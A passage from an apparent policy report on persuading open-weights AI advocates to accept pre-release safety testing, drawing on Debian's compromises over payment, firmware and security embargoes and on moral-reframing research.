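
Only question 1 matches the definition of an absolutist. The others help show whether the person means their answer. Someone who chooses (c) but accepts the rule in question 3 will not trade openness for money but will trade it to save lives. A negotiator should talk to this person about preventing harm and not bring up the computing grant. Someone who chooses (c) and then easily answers question 8 may have chosen (c) without much thought, unless they describe a situation where the rule protects openness elsewhere.

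No single answer to the later questions is enough to show that someone holds openness as a sacred value. Many of Lim and Baron's students who would have accepted a trade gave the equivalent of a yes to question 4. Question 6 deserves the least weight, because the evidence that absolutists ignore quantity is weak. Anger is more useful evidence when it accompanies answer (c), but some developers may be angry for ordinary reasons, such as losing a business.

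*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) illustrates why a survey should include both moral statements and questions about outcomes. It measures principled opposition to autonomous weapons with three statements, including one that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The paper acknowledges that these statements are less suitable for studying people whose opposition depends on results. To study those people, researchers would have to vary factors such as the weapons' performance or the harm to civilians. In the developers' questionnaire, questions 2 and 3 vary the outcome, while questions 4 and 5 ask about the principle.

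The choice of participants would affect the result as much as the wording. A survey of campaigners would probably overstate the share of absolutists, while a survey of everyone who has downloaded a model would understate it. The people who matter most to an agreement are those who train, host and adapt open models. An independent researcher should survey them and keep their answers anonymous, because developers who expected a government to read the results would have a reason to sound unwilling to compromise.

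Supporters of restrictions should answer the same question in reverse. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that it would be irresponsible to publish the weights of a model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction. Many people who agree would still make an exception if publication prevented something worse. Anyone who would not is also an absolutist, and a negotiator who had studied only open-weights advocates would not anticipate talks failing because of absolutists who support restrictions.

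## When have free software communities compromised, and when have they refused?

Free software developers have several times had to decide whether to compromise a principle. Their decisions are better evidence than answers to a questionnaire, because they affected software the developers cared about. The best-documented cases come from Debian, a volunteer project that has built a free operating system since 1993. About 1,000 developers can vote on its rules, and they work under a Social Contract, a short public list of promises to users and the free software community. They have accepted payment for some contributors and proprietary code in the installer. Much of the wider movement has also accepted temporary secrecy about security flaws. But the movement's leading organizations have consistently refused to recognize licences that limit who may use software, or for what.

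### Dunc-Tank

In September 2006, Debian's developers were trying to finish a new version, code-named Etch, by December 4. Anthony Towns, their elected leader, and several other prominent developers announced a fund called Dunc-Tank to speed up the work by paying the two release managers, Steve Langasek and Andreas Barth, to work on Etch full time for a month each. Bruce Byfield reported in *Organization to pay Debian developers begins work* that each would get $6,000 and that the first donors were Hewlett-Packard and the software company Xandros. The organizers presented the plan as an experiment and kept the money outside Debian.

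In *Position Statement to the Dunc-Tanc "experiment"* (Jaspert, Schmehl and colleagues, 2006), seventeen contributors objected to leading members of a volunteer project choosing two colleagues to pay. They thought this created a "two-class" project with an employer inside it, though they didn't mind companies paying people to improve Debian, which had happened for years. The two colleagues were release managers, who set deadlines and direct other people's work, so everyone else would be working unpaid toward a deadline set by the two people with a salary. A draft motion in *Resolutions concerning dunc-tank* (2006) included a similar complaint, that the payments devalued other volunteers' work.

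The developers voted in October. Debian voters rank the options on a ballot, so the results compare them in pairs. Debian's *General Resolution: Re-affirm support to the Debian Project Leader* (2006) reports that developers preferred wishing the fund success to declining to endorse it, by 177 votes to 128. Debian's *General Resolution: Recall the project leader* (2006) records that they also rejected a motion to remove Towns, by 277 to 48. Towns told Byfield that a small minority was firmly opposed and everyone else was willing to give the plan a try. His account was generous, since 42% had preferred not to endorse the fund.

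The opponents had more influence than their votes suggest. The 17 signatories included people who worked on security, publicity and the admission of new members. Jaspert and colleagues reported that contributors had already abandoned packages, cut back on security work and stopped publishing the newsletter weekly. Other critics launched a parody called Dunc-Bank, which aimed to delay Etch by reporting as many serious bugs as possible.

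Etch was late. Debian did not freeze its packages, the last major step before a release, until December 11, according to Byfield's *Dunc-Tank continues to make splash*, and released the new version in April 2007. Barth said the money had let him fix a couple of bugs a day, but that some good contributors had cut their involvement drastically before he started. This admission is fairly credible because he had taken the money himself. He blamed the delay on the usual critical bugs, though, and Debian had missed many deadlines without paying anyone.

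Eight years later, a different payment scheme caused little trouble. Raphaël Hertzog, who had been a member of Dunc-Tank, ran a company, Freexian, that collected money from businesses and paid developers to keep fixing security flaws in old versions of Debian. *Freexian's first report about Debian Long Term Support* (Hertzog, 2014) explains that everyone it paid had to publish a monthly report of their work. One of the first two people Freexian paid was Holger Levsen, who had signed the statement against Dunc-Tank.

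O'Neil, Muselli and colleagues (2020), in *Open Source Has Won and Lost the War*, found it significant that this scheme provoked no strong reaction. They noted that it did not involve the current version of Debian and was not organized centrally by Debian. Paid work had also become common by then. In their 2016 survey, 93 of 253 Debian developers (37%) said they were paid to contribute. When Freexian offered to fund improvements to Debian's own infrastructure in 2020, the debate was "unexpectedly short", according to Hertzog (2020) in *Funding Debian development projects with Freexian*.

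Debian's developers still care which jobs people get paid for. *Analysis of the Debian Developer Survey (2022)* (Gupta and Sánchez, 2023) reports that more than 80% of respondents supported paying for new features in Debian's own software, but fewer than 40% supported paying the people who guide applicants through the membership process. Respondents were also least keen on funding the committee that settles technical disputes and the managers who control membership. Very few wanted to hire outsiders. Freexian sponsored the survey and only 22% of eligible developers completed it, which limits it as evidence. But the answers fit the complaints of 2006, when the fund paid two people with authority over everyone else's schedule.

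### Does paying some contributors drive others away?

Opponents of Dunc-Tank also had a scientific argument. In *crowding out of intrinsic motivations* (Villa, 2006), Luis Villa of the GNOME desktop project had written about research on what happens when organizations start paying volunteers. *Proposal to fund Debian reveals debate about developers' motivations* reports that the Debian developer Lucas Nussbaum cited Villa's work to argue that payment can reduce overall participation.

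Research over the next two decades gives this argument only limited support. In *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software*, Omidmand and Nosratabadi (2026) combined correlations from 29 groups with 9,632 contributors to open source and similar projects, and found no sign that money crowds out enjoyment. If it did, contributors who earned or valued money should have reported enjoying the work less, and enjoyment should have been less strongly linked to effort where some contributors earned money. However, surveys of contributors tend to miss people who have left in protest. The analysis also left out ideology, the motive most relevant to principled advocates, because few studies had measured it.

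In *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source* (2023), Conti, Gupta and colleagues followed users of the code-sharing site GitHub over time to study GitHub Sponsors, a scheme that lets users pay developers directly. After the scheme began in 2019, developers who signed up to receive sponsorship created 54% more new repositories, or code projects, than other users. But once a developer got a first sponsor, the number of new repositories fell by 16%. The developers recorded as many changes to their code as before, so they don't seem to have lost interest in programming. The size of the payment made no clear difference. GitHub had matched up to $5,000 of a developer's sponsorship in the first year, and activity didn't noticeably change when the matching stopped.

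Conti and colleagues suspect that sponsorship turned a service to the community into a market exchange. Sponsored developers may instead have spent more time maintaining software their sponsors already used, which would be less worrying. Medappa, Tunc and Li, in *Sponsorship Funding in Open-Source Software*, found that sponsorship increased maintenance, such as reviewing other people's code, and on average left the creation of new code unchanged. But it crowded out new work among contributors who were more involved in the open source community. These contributors are probably the most like principled advocates, so the average may hide how such advocates react to sponsorship.

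Public funding seems to have increased code changes in some free software projects without significantly affecting the number of contributors. This finding comes from *Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026), in which a data scientist at the German agency that runs the Sovereign Tech Fund compared four projects the fund supported with similar unfunded ones. Four projects are too few to settle the question. *Systematic Literature Review of Commercial Participation in Open Source Software* (2024) links growing commercial participation to fewer new volunteers, but cites evidence that companies can attract volunteers when they act as collaborators.

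Some developers turn down money on principle. *Who, What, Why and How?* (2021), a study of GitHub Sponsors, found that a main reason people didn't participate was that they valued open source work for its non-monetary character. But they were refusing money for themselves, which is different from objecting when a colleague accepts it.

All of this money paid for work on open software. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, wrote in 1985 that there was nothing wrong with wanting pay for work, but that making money by restricting what users could do with a program was destructive. O'Neil and colleagues quote this as an early statement of a view he held for decades. Someone who agrees with Stallman could accept a salary for testing an open model and still regard payment for closing it as a bribe.

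### Debian's firmware vote

Debian's Social Contract promises that the system will remain "100% free". Many Wi-Fi, graphics and sound devices need firmware, a small program that runs on the device, and manufacturers often supply it without source code or under restrictive terms. Debian kept this firmware out of its official installer, so some people could not get online or hear anything while installing the system. In August 2022 Steve McIntyre, who had helped lead Dunc-Tank, proposed including the firmware in the installer.

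Simon Josefsson replied that the proposals would make Debian less of a free software system, in a message quoted in *Re: Changing how we handle non-free firmware* (Roeckx, 2022). Supporters of the change appealed to a different promise in the Social Contract, that Debian's priorities are its users and free software. When another developer suggested leaving the firmware off unless users selected it, someone asked in *Re: General resolution: non-free firmware* (2022) how users could select an option they could neither see nor hear. A blind user might need the firmware for the sound card before the installer could read its menus aloud.

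This turned the dispute into a tragic trade-off between two of Debian's own promises, and nobody was offering money to break either. The winning option, one of six on the ballot, put non-free firmware in the only official installer and added a sentence to the Social Contract to permit it. The results below come from Debian's *General Resolution: non-free firmware* (2022).

| Alternative to the winning option | Preferred the winner | Preferred the alternative |
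|---|---|---|
| Keep non-free software out of the installer | 279 | 74 |
| Include the firmware without changing the Social Contract | 229 | 72 |
| Include it, change the Social Contract and keep a fully free installer too | 169 | 163 |
| None of the above | 289 | 63 |

About a fifth of these voters (74 of 353) preferred refusing to compromise. Some may just have thought the change unwise, so the share of absolutists was probably lower. Most of the roughly 1,000 eligible developers didn't vote.

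The second row of the table is the most surprising. Both options would have produced the same installer, but voters preferred, by a wide margin, the one that changed the Social Contract and therefore needed a three-to-one majority. Fiske and Tetlock described officials hiding painful trade-offs in vague language, whereas Debian's developers wrote their exception into the rules. Perhaps people find it easier to accept a stated exception than to pretend that a promise never covered the case.

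The majority also made things easier for the losing side. The installer would tell users which firmware it had loaded and, where possible, let them disable it. McIntyre had seconded four of the five rival options and promised in *Steve's blog* to accept any result. After the vote, Ian Jackson pointed out in *General Resolution: non-free firmware: results* (2022) that six votes was a very narrow margin for dropping the free installer. He asked the project to help anyone who wanted to make an unofficial one. McIntyre agreed to keep the necessary options in the code, as Jackson's follow-up message shows. Debian 12, the first version with firmware in its official installer, came out in June 2023.

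Debian had made temporary exceptions before. In 2006 its developers considered releasing a new version, Etch, even though the kernel, the core of the operating system, contained firmware without source code. The proposal in Debian's *General Resolution: Handling source-less firmware in the Linux kernel* began with the duty to users. OSNews' *debian to keep leader release etch sooner* reports that the project voted to release Etch without waiting for a final solution. The same problem came up before the next release, Lenny. A proposal in Debian's *General Resolution: Lenny and resolving DFSG violations* cited both the duty to users and the promise of a fully free system.

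Debian made two temporary exceptions before it made a permanent one, which an advocate could cite as evidence of a slippery slope. But Debian moved the non-free firmware out of its kernel for the version it released in 2011. It made the permanent exception more than a decade later, because so much new hardware would not work without firmware.

### How embargoes on security flaws became acceptable

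Keeping security flaws secret is a harder compromise for people who believe in openness. Debian's Social Contract also promises not to hide problems and to keep the bug database public. Yet Debian's security team routinely keeps some flaws secret for a while as part of coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

Usually, a researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainers, and they agree on a date to make it public. Until then, the flaw is under embargo. The maintainers write a fix and may share it with the organizations that distribute the software, so that everyone can release it on the same day. The researcher then publishes the details. If the secret leaks or attacks begin, the embargo normally ends early.

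Security researchers argued for years about whether to publish the software flaws they found. In the 1990s, many grew tired of companies that ignored private reports and began posting flaws on Bugtraq, a public mailing list founded in 1993. Supporters of this approach, known as full disclosure, argued that publicity forced companies to act and gave users a chance to protect themselves. In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called it "information anarchy" because it also helped attackers.

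Deadlines gave both sides some of what they wanted. In 2000 a researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy published a policy that gave maintainers five working days to respond to a report of a flaw. The CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and companies handle flaws, adopted a standard 45-day limit. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has given developers 90 days since 2014. The researcher can publish when the time runs out, so a company can't keep a flaw secret by doing nothing.

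Free software projects often insisted on shorter embargoes on security flaws. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argued in 2005 that delaying disclosure mostly gave people excuses for not fixing things. The kernel's developers still set up a private security contact that year, but they allowed only brief embargoes. Linux distributors share reports on a private list that limits embargoes to 14 days. Debian's handbook for developers justifies the secrecy as a way for distributors to coordinate and reduce users' exposure to attack. As with firmware, the argument for an exception to openness was a duty to users.

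These arrangements have caused resentment when they were long or unequal. Researchers told Intel and other chipmakers about the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre in mid-2017, but the public did not learn of them until January 2018. The developers of the free operating system FreeBSD heard only in late December, and those of OpenBSD, a similar system, got no warning. Linux developers complained that Intel had kept them from working together on a fix. They still accepted embargoes, however, and in 2019 they wrote their own procedure for handling secret hardware flaws.

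### Why free software organizations refuse limits on use

Free software organizations have been much less flexible about limits on use. In the early 2000s the programmer Douglas Crockford, who popularized the JSON data format, released some software under an ordinary permissive licence with one extra sentence: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." The restriction was very mild, and Crockford treated it partly as a joke. He liked to tell audiences that an IBM lawyer had asked for an exception, and that he had given the company and its "minions" permission to use his software for evil.

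The Free Software Foundation and Debian both classified Douglas Crockford's JSON licence as non-free because it requires that the software "be used for Good, not Evil". In 2009 Google refused to host a project that used the licence, and in 2016 the Apache Software Foundation barred its projects from including code under it. Other programmers wrote replacements to avoid the clause. In 2022 the maintainers of Crockford's Java version put it in the public domain. The refusals look like loyalty to a rule, since nobody was defending a wish to do evil. There was also a practical objection, because no lawyer can tell a company exactly which uses count as good.

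Debian's 1997 guidelines require that a free licence not discriminate against any person, group or field of endeavour, and the Open Source Initiative adopted the same requirements for its definition of open source. Developers may still choose a licence that breaks this rule, but Debian will not include their software in its system, and the Open Source Initiative will not recognize it as open source.

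Communities also rejected restrictions that had more serious moral reasons behind them. In 2018 a maintainer of the JavaScript tool Lerna changed its licence to exclude companies that worked with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The other maintainers reversed the change within about a day. The following year Coraline Ada Ehmke published the Hippocratic License, which forbids uses that violate human rights. The Open Source Initiative said the licence was not open source. Ehmke ran for the organization's board in 2020, hoping to change its position, and lost.

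Ehmke's Hippocratic License also set openness against another serious moral aim, so a tragic trade-off does not guarantee a compromise. The case differed from the firmware vote in two ways. Debian had already promised to serve its users, but neither its guidelines nor the open source definition contains a similar promise to people whom users might harm. Firmware also let more people use Debian, while the licence would have barred some people from using the software it covered.

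Developers have resisted commercial limits too. O'Neil and colleagues report that prominent community members called the database company Redis "clueless" when it adopted a licence meant to stop Amazon from profiting from its work without paying. In 2024 Redis put similar limits on its main database. Within days, several of the database's contributors started an open copy called Valkey, with support from Amazon and Google. Redis brought back an open source licence the next year. Amazon and Google had business reasons for helping, so the episode is weak evidence of principle, but it shows how quickly a community can escape a restriction when it already has the code.

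AI developers have been more willing to accept limits on use. In 2022 BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, published the weights of its language model BLOOM under a "responsible AI licence". The licence bans 13 kinds of use, including giving medical advice, and anyone who shares a modified version must impose the same bans. The Open Source Initiative does not regard such licences as open source. Yet Daniel McDuff and colleagues estimated that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted responsible AI licences by the end of 2023. Many of these were probably versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose licence required people to keep the restrictions. Many developers thus tolerated the terms, though they may not have liked them.

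### What the accepted requests share

Requests to free software communities seem to have fared better when they were short, applied equally, left the community in charge and were justified by its own charter. But few of them met all four conditions.

| Request | Short? | Same rule for everyone? | Run by the community? | Reason from its charter? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunc-Tank | One month each | No, two people chosen | No, an outside fund | Partly, a timely release for users | Won the vote, but some contributors withdrew |
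| Paid support for old versions | No | Open to Debian contributors | Partly, through a private company | Partly, longer support for users | Little protest |
| Firmware in the installer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, the duty to users | Accepted |
| Embargoes on Linux flaws | Usually days or weeks | Same time limit, but unequal access | Mostly | Yes, protecting users | Accepted, with complaints |
| "Good, not Evil" | No | Yes | No | No | Refused |
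| Hippocratic License | No | No, it excludes some users | No | No | Refused |
| BigScience's licence | No | Yes | Written by the project itself | Yes, its own ethical charter | Refused as open source, but widely used |

The firmware exception won easily even though it is permanent, so a compromise doesn't have to be short. Dunc-Tank's request was short, but it still split the community. Time limits probably matter most when people suspect, as full-disclosure supporters did, that the other side would otherwise delay forever.

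Equal treatment seems to explain more. The loudest complaints were about who had been chosen for Dunc-Tank and who had been told about Meltdown. But Crockford's clause applied to everyone and was still rejected. A reason from the community's own charter looks more important, and BigScience's licence supports this. Its researchers had written an ethical charter before they released the model, so they weren't breaking an older promise of unrestricted use. Still, the four conditions often occur together, and seven well-known cases aren't enough to separate their effects.

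Debian may also be more flexible than the most committed advocates. The Free Software Foundation has long declined to endorse Debian because the project hosts non-free software alongside its free system. A negotiator who expected the foundation to compromise as readily as Debian's voters could be badly disappointed.

### Where the comparison with model weights breaks down

An embargo on a software flaw is supposed to end in publication, whereas a developer who withholds a model's weights may never release them. Users also keep the program and its source code during an embargo and miss only early knowledge of the flaw, but withholding weights denies them the model itself. Accepting two weeks of secrecy about a flaw is therefore poor evidence that someone would accept an indefinite hold on a model.

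Outsiders who want a model's weights also have less leverage than a researcher who has found a flaw. The researcher can publish the flaw if the company misses the deadline, but the outsiders have nothing to publish, so they depend on the developer to keep its promise. They can't easily copy Valkey's example either, because although anyone can continue an older open version of a model, recreating a newer one takes the data and a great deal of computing power.

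A fix can also make a software flaw safe to discuss, at least for users who install it, but there may be no such fix for a dangerous model. During Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3, defenders could repair some of the software the model might attack, but such repairs would not help much against a model that could assist with biological weapons. For such a model, the usual argument for ending an embargo, that users now have protection, might never apply.

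Finally, free software developers and open-weights advocates may want different things. Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot*, argues that free software began as a campaign for computer users but ended up mainly freeing developers. He sees a similar mixture of aims among open-weights supporters today. Appeals to their duty to users persuaded Debian's developers because they had promised to put users first. Many people who publish or campaign for open weights have made no such promise, and some care more about scientific access or competition. A negotiator would need to offer them a different reason to compromise.

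## Can a restriction be argued for from the advocates' own values?

Debian's developers accepted proprietary firmware partly because supporters of the change appealed to a promise the project had already made to its users. Psychologists call this moral reframing, which means arguing for a position from values the listener already holds, even if the speaker reached it for other reasons. In experiments, it has shifted opinions on subjects from same-sex marriage to military spending, usually slightly. But most participants were members of the public who read one short article, and moral arguments can also make people less willing to compromise.

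### The main experiments

Most research on moral reframing concerns American politics. It draws on moral foundations theory, which sorts people's moral concerns into five groups: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. On average, American liberals put more weight on care and fairness than conservatives do, and less on the other three.

Feinberg and Willer (2013) found in *The moral roots of environmental attitudes* that videos and newspaper opinion pieces about the environment appealed to care more than to any other moral concern. They suspected that this left conservatives unmoved, so they gave 308 people one of three texts. One described the harm people were doing to the environment, another described pollution as contamination that people needed to clean up, and the third was a history of neckties. Among the more conservative participants, support for protecting the environment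 was 0.60 points higher after the contamination text than after the harm text, and 0.39 points higher than after the necktie text. After the contamination text, their support no longer differed measurably from that of liberals, although the two groups still differed in how strongly they believed in global warming.

The same researchers then tried other policies and tested whether the method worked on liberals. The table shows four experiments in *From Gulf to Bridge* (Feinberg and Willer, 2015), each with 258 to 306 participants.

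| Policy | Comparison text | Reframed argument | Audience | Gain in support (scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Affordable Care Act | Health coverage is a basic right | Uninsured people mean more disease | Conservatives | 0.38 |
| High military spending | The military unites the nation | The military helps poor people gain equal standing | Liberals | 0.52 |
| Same-sex marriage | All citizens deserve equal treatment | Same-sex couples are patriotic Americans | Conservatives | 0.58 |
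| English as the official language | The history of neckties | Learning English protects immigrants from discrimination | Liberals | 0.42 |

In the marriage experiment, the patriotic argument also did better than an unrelated article about skiing by 0.52 points, so its gain over the usual argument did not come only from the usual argument annoying conservatives. Participants' answers suggest that the reframed arguments worked by making a policy seem to fit their own values.

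These audiences were less hostile than the labels suggest. The average participant was fairly liberal, and the figures for "conservatives" are estimates for someone more conservative than that average. In the environmental experiment, such a person would score about 4.4 on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative). Moving someone near the middle by half a point is much easier than persuading a person who has campaigned for open software for 15 years.

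Few people argue from the other side's values unprompted. Feinberg and Willer asked 93 liberals to write something that would convince conservatives to support same-sex marriage, with a chance of a $50 bonus if it worked. Only 9% appealed to conservative values, while 74% appealed to liberal ones and 34% contradicted conservative values. Conservatives who wrote for liberals did no better. Most people shown the reframed argument recognized it as more persuasive, but 20% of the liberals who did said they wouldn't use it. A security official writing to open-weights advocates would probably make the same mistake by appealing to national security with people who distrust governments.

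### Replications and failures

Later experiments have produced weaker and less consistent results. *Moral reframing of messages about mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Kaplan, Vaccaro and colleagues, 2023) found that appeals to protecting the community and America reduced anti-mask beliefs in a preregistered study of 597 conservatives. (In a preregistered study, researchers publish their predictions before they collect the data.) But *Green and Good?*, a preregistered experiment on climate messages with 715 Americans, found no benefit from matching the message to a person's values. In *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates*, the first of two experiments clearly supported reframing, but the second supported it only partly.

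When reframing works, it changes opinions only a little. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* tested arguments for nine moral positions and found an average shift of about five points, which the paper describes as small relative to the scale. Behaviour may be harder to change than opinion. *Moral Foundational Framing and Its Impact on Attitudes and Behaviours* reports that appeals to care and fairness made people more willing to vote for a candidate who supported refugees, but did not lead them to do more for refugees.

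Reviews of the wider research on moral appeals are somewhat more encouraging. *Forced to Face the Truth*, by Frohly, Galbiati and colleagues, combined more than 400 studies of moral reminders and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations, which is small but useful. The reminders backfired significantly in 12% of the studies. But many of the reminders only prompt people to do what they already think is right, which is easier than changing their minds. *Framing Morality*, a review of 57 experiments, concludes that moral appeals work best when they match the audience's values, that practical appeals are sometimes just as persuasive, and that moral appeals can backfire with ideologically resistant audiences. Principled advocates may well be such an audience.

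Misjudging the listener's values seems to be a large part of the problem. *Red, blue, and morally alike* (Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on climate messages with 3,455 people. Care and compassion was the top value for most liberals and most conservatives. Messages written for a person's actual top value helped modestly, but messages that assumed the wrong one backfired among moderates and conservatives. *Green and Good?* also found that people judged mismatched messages less effective.

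Open-weights advocates are easy to misjudge because they support the same policy for very different reasons. A negotiator who assumes that they all care about software freedom will bore the scientists among them and may irritate the companies. It would be safer to ask them what they would lose if a model stayed closed before writing the argument.

### A persuaded person may be less willing to compromise

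The research most relevant to AI tested arguments against new technologies. In *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* (2022), Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 Americans. Participants read about crime surveillance in the first experiment and hiring algorithms in the other two. Some read a neutral description, some a moral argument against the technology, such as that it was harmful or unfair, and others a practical argument about cost and inefficiency.

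Both kinds of argument increased opposition to the technology by similar amounts, between 0.42 and 0.78 standard deviations. Moral arguments also strengthened moral conviction by 0.16 to 0.55 standard deviations, while practical arguments weakened it by 0.10 to 0.20, though the smallest of those decreases was not statistically significant. The researchers measured moral conviction by asking how far people's position rested on their beliefs about right and wrong.

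Kodapanakkal and colleagues' third experiment also measured willingness to compromise. Participants who had read the moral argument were more likely to support a political candidate who refused all concessions. All participants then played a game for real money, choosing one of six policies that ranged from full use of the hiring algorithm to none. The researchers told them that their partner held the opposite view and that they would reach a deal only if both chose the same policy. Those who had read the moral argument offered their partner less than those who had read the neutral description, by 0.16 standard deviations. The practical argument, which had weakened moral conviction, made no clear difference to what participants offered.

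Moral arguments increased anger and disgust, which may explain the hardening. Disgust also accounted for part of the persuasive effect of Feinberg and Willer's text about contamination, so the same emotion may both persuade listeners and make them stubborn.

*Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages* found that moral arguments persuaded people better than practical ones when their attitude was already a moral one, while practical arguments worked better on everyone else. A negotiator may therefore find that practical arguments leave principled advocates unmoved, and that moral arguments persuade them but make the next compromise harder. Suppose an advocate comes to believe that publishing an untested model is wrong. They will support a testing requirement, but they might also refuse to exempt small developers, whose support the negotiator needs.

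The dilemma may be milder than it sounds. In Kodapanakkal and colleagues' experiments, the effects on compromise were small, and practical arguments worked well even though participants already had fairly strong moral convictions about the technologies. The researchers caution that attitudes to these technologies may be less politicized than attitudes to abortion. They also point out that entrenching a view is a problem only for someone who wants a compromise. A campaigner who thinks everyone should refuse to publish untested models would welcome it.

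A negotiator could perhaps use moral arguments to explain why a test is needed, then discuss its length, cost and staffing in practical terms. Practical arguments should be enough for commercial supporters of open weights, who have less moral conviction.

### Turning a taboo trade-off into a tragic one

Reframing can also change what people think they are being asked to trade. People who resent a taboo trade-off may respect a tragic one, in which both values are sacred. Scientific American's *A Taboo Exchange* gives an example from Tetlock's research, in which people were more willing to sell their organs for transplants when they heard that it was the only way to prevent deaths. The sale still involves money, but its purpose is now to save lives.

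To present a delay in this way, a negotiator must play down any payment, name another value the advocate holds sacred, and show that nobody can fully protect both that value and openness. A negotiator who offers a computing grant for a two-month delay is asking the advocate to put a price on openness. If the negotiator instead asks for the delay because the model might help someone start an epidemic, the advocate is being asked to weigh openness against human life.

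The claim that nobody can protect both values is the easiest to attack. An advocate will look for a third option, such as removing dangerous biology from the training data, and if one exists, the tragic choice was false. A negotiator who exaggerates the need to choose will also find it hard to make the argument again. The experiments don't show how long people keep accepting such a trade-off after critics have had time to reply.

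### Five ways to reframe a sacred value

In *Reframing Sacred Values* (2008), Atran and the political scientist Robert Axelrod suggest several more specific methods, drawn from historical cases and from interviews with Israeli and Palestinian leaders. They argue that people almost never admit to abandoning a sacred value but often disagree about how it applies to a particular case, which leaves room to negotiate.

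**Dropping outdated claims.** Hamas's 1988 covenant cites *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, an antisemitic forgery, although Hamas leaders admitted in private that it might not be factual. Atran and Axelrod thought that Hamas could renounce the claim without giving up its cause, and that Israel could likewise renounce the slogan that Palestine was a land without people. In the AI dispute, supporters of restrictions could admit that some early warnings were wrong. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for months for fear of misuse, then released it after finding no strong evidence of it. Open-weight advocates could stop describing every release restriction as a ban.

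**Using ambiguity.** In the Second World War, the United States demanded Japan's unconditional surrender, while the Japanese insisted on keeping their emperor. The Americans made clear that they would let him keep his title and still called the surrender unconditional. "Open" is similarly ambiguous because it doesn't specify how soon a developer must publish. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks and still released an open model. Limits on use leave much less room for ambiguity because the free software movement has written down exactly which freedoms a user must have.

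**Shifting the context.** Cadets at West Point, the US military academy, learn a formal code of truthfulness and obedience, and an informal code of loyalty to one another. Army leaders sometimes let loyalty take priority by not punishing cadets who refuse to inform on their friends. Open source developers also follow different rules in different situations. They normally share everything, but they keep a newly found security flaw secret until there is a fix. A negotiator could ask them to treat a dangerous ability in an AI model the same way.

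An advocate could put safety first until a test is finished, without renouncing openness. Abraham Lincoln and David Ben-Gurion ranked their goals provisionally in this way. Lincoln was willing to postpone emancipation to save the Union, and Ben-Gurion accepted a Jewish state without Jerusalem. Atran and Axelrod note with approval that a provisional ranking can become lasting, as when Ben-Gurion later argued against settling the West Bank. That possibility gives an advocate who fears that a temporary delay will never end a reason to refuse.

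**Reassigning responsibility.** In early 2008, Israel held the Palestinian party Fatah partly responsible for rockets fired from Gaza, although its rival Hamas controlled the territory. Blaming Hamas alone would have taken some pressure off Fatah but protected Israel's cooperation with it. Similarly, an official who blames "open-source AI" for an attack forces Mozilla and EleutherAI to defend a developer they may consider reckless. If the official instead blamed the developer for skipping the test, they could agree.

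The evidence for these methods is much weaker than the evidence for moral reframing. Atran and Axelrod chose their cases knowing how they ended, and other causes often contributed. Japan surrendered after two atomic bombs and a Soviet declaration of war, so the careful wording can explain only part of the outcome. Hamas published a new statement of principles in 2017 that did not mention the *Protocols*, but the conflict later became far deadlier. The methods are best treated as a list of things to try.

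### One request for three advocates

Suppose a negotiator wants a developer to delay publishing a powerful model until independent testers have checked whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The three versions of this request below are invented. One is meant to appeal to an advocate who wants open models for science, one to an advocate who fears concentrated power, and one to an advocate who defends users' freedom.

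To the scientist, the negotiator could write:

> You want other researchers to be able to study this model. Nobody yet knows how much it would help an untrained person grow a dangerous virus, and that is worth testing properly. Biologists already submit risky experiments for review before they begin. If you wait for the test, you can publish the results alongside the weights, and everyone who works with the model will understand it better.

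The scientist's strongest answer is that a test nobody can repeat is poor science. Outside researchers find problems that official testers miss, and they need the weights to do it. The testers might also keep their results secret because the details would be dangerous, and then other researchers would never get the promised knowledge. The negotiator could offer vetted scientists access to the weights during the delay. That would allow independent checks, but somebody would still have to decide who counts as a scientist. The negotiator can add that if researchers discover a danger after the model is released, the release can't be undone.

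The advocate who fears concentrated power needs a different argument:

> You don't want a handful of organizations to have power over everybody else. A small group that could make a pandemic virus would have that kind of power, and nobody could vote it out. An attack would also give governments an excuse to restrict every open model and leave AI to the companies you trust least. We are asking those companies to take the same test.

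This advocate can answer that the test creates a new concentration of power, because whoever runs it decides which models the public may have. Large closed companies can afford lobbyists to shape the rules, and a test before release wouldn't stop them from using their own untested models internally. PPC Land (2026) cites an Axios report in which an anonymous source said that leading AI labs, or people allied with them, asked the government roughly two to four times a year to ban open-source models. That isn't proof, but an advocate has good reason to ask who would choose the testers.

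For the defender of user freedom, the negotiator has to separate publishing a model from using it:

> Users should be free to run, study, change and share any program they have. This request limits none of these freedoms. Once the weights are released, no licence will restrict what anyone does with them. We are asking the developer to voluntarily publish a little later, for the sake of people who never chose to run the program and could die because someone else did.

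The advocate's best reply is to ask what happens if the model fails the test. If the developer then keeps the weights private, users lose the model altogether, so the request was for more than a delay. The advocate could also accept a developer's voluntary decision to wait but object to a law that requires it, arguing that freedom which depends on an examiner's permission isn't freedom. Rewording the request wouldn't answer these objections, because a test that could never stop a release would have little purpose.

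The negotiator can meet much of the scientist's objection by widening access to the test, and some of the objection about power by choosing independent testers and applying the rules to closed companies. The defender of user freedom is the hardest to satisfy, and the absolutists are probably in this group. The three messages must also be consistent, because advocates learn what the others are told. If the negotiator promises the scientist full publication of the results but assures a government that they will stay secret, someone will notice the contradiction.

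### Anthropic's post of July 27

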